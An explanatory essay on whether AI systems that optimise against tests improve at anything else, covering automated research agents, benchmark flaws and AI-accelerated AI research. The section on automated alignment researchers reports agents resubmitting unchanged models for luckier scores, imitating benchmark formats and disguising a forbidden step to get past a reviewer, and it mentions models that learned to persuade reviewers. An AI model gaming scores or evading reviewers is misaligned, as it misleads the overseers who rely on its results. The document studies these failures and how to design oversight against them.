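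The agents hardly searched by AlphaEvolve's standards, so this was not over-optimisation. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agents tended to drop their more attractive claims and report negative results.

The closest thing to a score was a set of AI reviews that the agents could request as they worked. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. But it listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the verdict of an outside AI reviewer that was more lenient than the others. The agents could learn from a low mark that the paper was bad, but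 not which of its ideas to replace. It is also unclear how good the reviews were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both papers.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues release most of the material so that other experts can judge it.

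### Automated researchers with several scores

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a more measurable task. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, invented claims and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

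Each behaviour had three to five public benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third. The ordinary average is about 62%, but the geometric mean is only 34%, so the method ranks below one that closes 40% on all three. If a method brings no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

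The gains carried over to tests that the agents hadn't optimised for. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further testing, so it was no longer an unseen test of the methods they chose. Those methods also improved behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the results did not generalise.

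The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, after up to eight hours' work on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But the people had one attempt and couldn't see any results, while the automated score was the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledged both problems and did not treat the comparison as direct. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

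The agents sometimes tried to exploit the noise. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat, ranked in the top three for its behaviour, and the researchers excluded all 39. They warned that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might do better.

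They also tried a version of novelty search in two additional runs, where the agents could only test methods that another model judged sufficiently new. The winning methods scored at least as well on the optimised benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. In the simulated conversations, the new method for discouraging power-seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the new method for discouraging flattery did worse. As in the mazes, searching for novelty found solutions that might otherwise have been missed, but did not ensure that they were good.

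All of this depended on benchmarks people had already built. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to specify and supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Researchers would then be confident in a system they had not made safe. Experts could see that the papers produced by Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad, but a persuasive paper with a hidden error would be much harder to deal with.

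### Exact checking and transfer

| Case | What judged the results | Room for false success | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame tables | The rules of chess | Almost none | Nothing automatic beyond the positions covered |
| AlphaEvolve | A scoring program | Large, unless the scoring is exact or conservative | Some formulas for all sizes, and ideas for human proofs |
| Manuscripts with Lean proofs | A proof checker | Small, mainly in how people state the problem | Depends on what mathematicians can learn from the proofs |
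| Automated alignment researchers | Several benchmarks | Lucky repeats and imitation of test formats | Gains on an unseen benchmark, in conversations and in larger models |
| Agents answering open research questions | Expert reviewers, after the work was finished | Hard to judge from two rejected papers | A few minor findings |

The endgame tables have the best verifier but their results transferred least, while the alignment benchmarks are much weaker verifiers but produced methods that worked elsewhere. So an exact check ensures that a success is real, but not that it generalises. Generality came from requiring one solution to work in many cases, such as one program for many sizes or one training method for several benchmarks. A company could get some of the same benefit without a better verifier by making its coding model write one date routine that has to pass separate tests for payroll,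 train bookings and library fines.

Hard search needs scores that guide it to produce discoveries, and neither of Kirgis and colleagues' research questions had such scores. People who want to automate such work could try breaking it into parts that a program can score, but in the maze, the obvious way of doing this failed in 37 of 40 runs.

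## Would AI that improves itself against tests improve at anything else?

AI companies want to automate AI research, and parts of it already have scores that can guide a search. Agents can try thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that make a model predict text better or finish more programming tasks. Each model might then help to build a better successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

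Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that an AI that improves itself against tests would mostly get better at those tests. Many people instead expect such an AI to soon overtake humans at nearly everything.

### Practice that a data centre can't provide

Reed accepts that AI may take over AI research. He doubts that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would soon produce a system that can cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. His argument has five steps:

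1. Getting good at most tasks takes practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies lack the data that a model would need to practise.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap.
5. So the practice has to come from using AI in real work, which is slow and expensive.

In support of the first step, Reed points to how uneven AI abilities are, with models that outscore law graduates on the bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models. By its account, one engineer spends a week on each environment, which fixes a single failure that someone has observed in a leading model. If training generalised well, he argues, developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time. (They might still pay for such fixes if training generalised only fairly well.)

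The second step depends on the difference between text about a task and a record of people doing it. The internet has plenty of advice on how to negotiate, but few complete negotiations with their outcomes. A model trained on the advice learns to write advice that reads well. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because programs are themselves text and public archives contain huge numbers of them.

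He gives two reasons for the fourth step. Automated researchers can't tell whether a simulation teaches a skill if they have no access to the real task. Some of the data also don't exist yet, because people reveal what they want only when they choose between real offers, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. Reed calls the second partly a guess, and a company could pay people to record their work. He would, however, count that as the slow and expensive contact with the economy that he predicts in his conclusion. The fourth step is much more convincing for customers' tastes than for tasks with known rules. An engineer can simulate the load on a bridge quite accurately, but nobody can calculate how voters will react to a candidate they haven't met.

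### Friction inside the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects no sudden take-off, but for mostly different reasons, which he set out in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Runaway improvement requires a loop that runs without people, gains that grow from one round to the next, and no loss of efficiency. Lambert thinks AI is already helping to improve itself, but friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

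The first kind of friction is close to Reed's argument. Agents can already reduce a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful to people. Training a leading model means improving many things at once, and most of the difficulty is in gaining the last few per cent without making the model worse at something else.

The second comes from running many similar agents in parallel. They tend to have the same ideas, and they still depend on a few good researchers and on the time that experiments take. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share p of the work can be divided among s workers and the rest can't, then

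speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

Suppose agents can divide up 80% of a research project. A hundred agents would finish the project 4.8 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 would finish it only 5.0 times as fast, because the other 20% would still take the same time. The last kind of friction is organisational, since people decide which projects get the most expensive computing.

Only the first of these concerns overfitting. The other two would slow down a company even if its tests were perfect. If Reed is right, scores inside an AI company could rise quickly while the models' usefulness elsewhere lags, whereas if Lambert is right, even the scores should rise fairly steadily.

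### What happened when researchers shared a test set?

Machine learning researchers have long had a similar worry about their own work. Thousands of them tune their models against the same public test sets, and each published score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

An artificial example shows how much such scores can reveal about a test's hidden answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and anyone can submit a set of answers and learn its score. Someone submits 400 sets of coin tosses, reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and then takes the majority answer to each question across all 400 sets. After the reversal, the sets average about 51.3% correct. Combining these small advantages makes the majority answer right on about 69% of the questions, though the vote would do no better than chance on new ones. The best single set would have scored only about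 55%, so most of the gain over chance comes from combining the earlier scores.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. An analyst can check an idea on the held-back data only through a program, which compares the result there with the result on the training data. If the two are close, the program returns the training result, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-back result with random noise added. The threshold is noisy too, and the program stops answering once it has reported too many discrepancies. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual held-back cases.

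Dwork and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which none of the 10,000 attributes were related to the labels. An analyst who repeatedly consulted an ordinary holdout set got a classifier that appeared more than 60% accurate. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

In practice, researchers have overfitted to shared test sets less than the theory allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point of improvement between models on the old photographs corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. If reuse of the old test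 sets had caused the fall, later models should have improved less on the new photographs than on the old ones, because they came after many more rounds of tuning.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the fall on ImageNet to the replication itself. The replicators had tried to match the original test's difficulty by measuring how many people agreed with each photograph's label. With only a few people per photograph, some hard photographs looked easy by chance, so the new set was harder than intended. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues found that about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall remained.

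Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found a similar result in 2019 in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and the organisers use another part for the final ranking. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions, and the clearest exceptions tended to have very small test sets or test data that the organisers hadn't split at random.

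The likely reason is that honest entrants, unlike the coin tosser, submit models that already fit a large training set and use their scores to choose among a few reasonable options. Automated researchers may be less restrained, since they can make far more submissions, and some of the agents in the alignment experiments resubmitted unchanged models hoping for a luckier score.

These results are reassuring only about sampling error, because the new ImageNet photographs had the same kind of labels as the old ones and Kaggle's two sets of scores use the same measure.

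### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified, for several years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 bugs from real open-source projects. Experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. A model reads a description of the bug and changes the code without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests that came with the original human fix succeed and nothing else breaks.

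OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, but the tests also covered two others the original programmer had repaired at the same time.

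OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
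| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Tasks judged flawed | About 82 | 200 (agents, with a researcher's final decision) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of all tasks | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 16% for SWE-bench Verified is higher than an earlier estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the share of invalid problems between 5% and 10%.

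Most of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified cause correct repairs to fail the tests, so they make scores too low and aren't themselves a sign of overfitting. But if 82 problems are practically impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model can't score much above 84% without guessing what the tests require or remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the option the tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

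The best score on SWE-bench Pro is higher than the share of sound tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the agents found only 531 tasks free of serious flaws, and the engineers found only 482. The model must have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents judged broken, or 105 that the engineers did. Some of these tasks have tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair passes. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer, though OpenAI had found fewer signs of leaked answers in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a whole repair.

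OpenAI carried out both audits and competes on both tests, so independent checks would be useful. But it was withdrawing its own earlier advice, which makes a self-serving result less likely.

### Would a project accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide what goes into it, may still reject a change that passes sound tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

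The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the fault or broke code elsewhere.

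SWE-bench scores overstated how useful the models were, but the rate at which people accepted the code rose along with the scores. Reed cites this result as a sign that developers can raise the scores without raising acceptance, which the data don't support. Acceptance rose by perhaps 9.6 points a year less than the scores, and this difference largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that had led the field on release. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

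METR also didn't claim that the gap shows a basic lack of ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after a maintainer objects. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

### Can skill carry over without practice?

One reply to Reed is that general skills will transfer from programming to other work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd describes a common expectation that a model with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. There is evidence of some transfer. For example, Ren and colleagues found that mathematics training also improved performance in programming and science. But shortcuts can transfer too, as cheating did in *Countdown-Code*, and success on longer programming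 tasks is only weak evidence that a model can negotiate well.

A reader of Reed's essay objected that generalisation can arrive suddenly, as in grokking, so weak transfer today needn't mean weak transfer later. However, the networks that grokked arithmetic had trained on a large share of all possible problems, whereas Reed's complaint is that most of the relevant problems are missing from the data.

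Another reply is that a system could be deployed with few practical skills and learn quickly on the job. Reed doubts that developers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. This is one of his weaker answers, because developers can hold back whole kinds of problems, such as an unfamiliar game or a new programming language, and measure how fast a system picks them up. They would learn less this way about tasks where the feedback comes from people and takes months.

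A system that learns on the job also gets the outside signal that Reed says it needs, so the remaining dispute is about speed. If 10,000 copies each work for a day and share what they learn, they gain about 27 years of experience. This would make deployment much less of a bottleneck in customer service, where most feedback arrives within minutes. It would help less with a drug trial that takes three years to produce a result.

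Simulated practice works when the rules are known, as they were for AlphaZero. A reader of Lambert's essay made a similar case for mathematics, which can supply almost unlimited training problems. Neither example extends to customers or voters, whose reactions a simulator can only approximate. If the approximation is wrong, an agent trained on it will learn to please the simulated customers instead of real ones.

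Reed underrates the reply that AI could make better use of scarce data. A little data may be enough if a model already knows most of what a task requires, and the experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model can work out which task to do even from unreliable labels. Reed is right that no learning method can extract anything from zero examples, and better use of data would not help with facts that appear nowhere in it, such as what a particular company wants.

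None of these replies depends on computing power, the most discussed bottleneck. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that more efficient training runs and experiments might let AI progress keep accelerating despite limited computing power. More than a year before Reed's essay, one of its first readers replied that Goodhart's law would undermine the software without people in the loop to evaluate it.

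### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is an unusually favourable test case because much of it is programming, and AI companies use their own products, so their agents get feedback from real work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to close to the maximum fifteen months later. But repeating an experiment is easier to check than choosing one, and Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a similar view and adds that other evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

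Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by a measure Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and does none of it without them. Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

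The index measures who does the work, and is a poor guide to its speed or quality. If 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time that the rest took, the whole would go 2.7 times as fast, yet AI's share of the work could be 26% in both cases.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gives a more direct estimate. METR had access to staff, internal data and scores of unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though that share is very uncertain. Staff used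 AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, far more than the gain METR estimated.

This is hard to reconcile with Lambert's straight line, though one year is a short record and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. His point about supervision looks sounder. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, which uses the company's own figures, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

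METR's estimate doesn't refute Reed. It comes from an index of test scores, and METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Reed would expect progress on such tasks to accelerate whether or not the models were getting better at anything else. To find out whether they were, someone would have to track tasks outside the laboratory over the same period, with people judging the results as METR's maintainers did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures that don't rely on benchmarks, including how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes on capital.

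Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

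### What an improvement loop needs

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that revise their own work, train on their own output or do AI research. It found that self-improvement works best when the check on it is strong, as in mathematics and programming, where a program can verify answers, and deteriorates where a model has to judge itself. In nearly all the papers, people still audited the results. Most of the papers were only months old, and the survey could include only what AI companies choose to publish.

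Suppose the company with the date program lets its coding model rewrite its own training procedure every week, and keeps each change that raises the score on a million date tests. To find out whether the model is still learning what customers want, the company needs information that isn't in those tests. Fault reports from customers would supply some. For example, a historian might report that the program handles dates before 1752 in a way nobody wanted.

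The company also needs test cases the model never trains on, and it should reveal as little as possible about the results. Under Russo and Zou's bound, 20 exact scores on 1,000 held-back cases can inflate the apparent accuracy by at most about 26 percentage points on average, and 20 pass-or-fail verdicts by at most about 8. Real inflation is usually far smaller, as ImageNet and Kaggle show. Some of the held-back cases should also come from a different source than the training tests, such as real bookings whose lengths customers have confirmed.

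Finally, somebody has to review the program itself, as METR's maintainers did. The model shouldn't be able to choose the reviewers, write their instructions or alter the tools they use. If the company also trains the model on their approval, the model may learn to persuade them, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments did. Reviewers' feedback is too useful to discard, so the company could split the reviewers into two groups, training on one group's verdicts and using the other's only to decide whether to release the new version.
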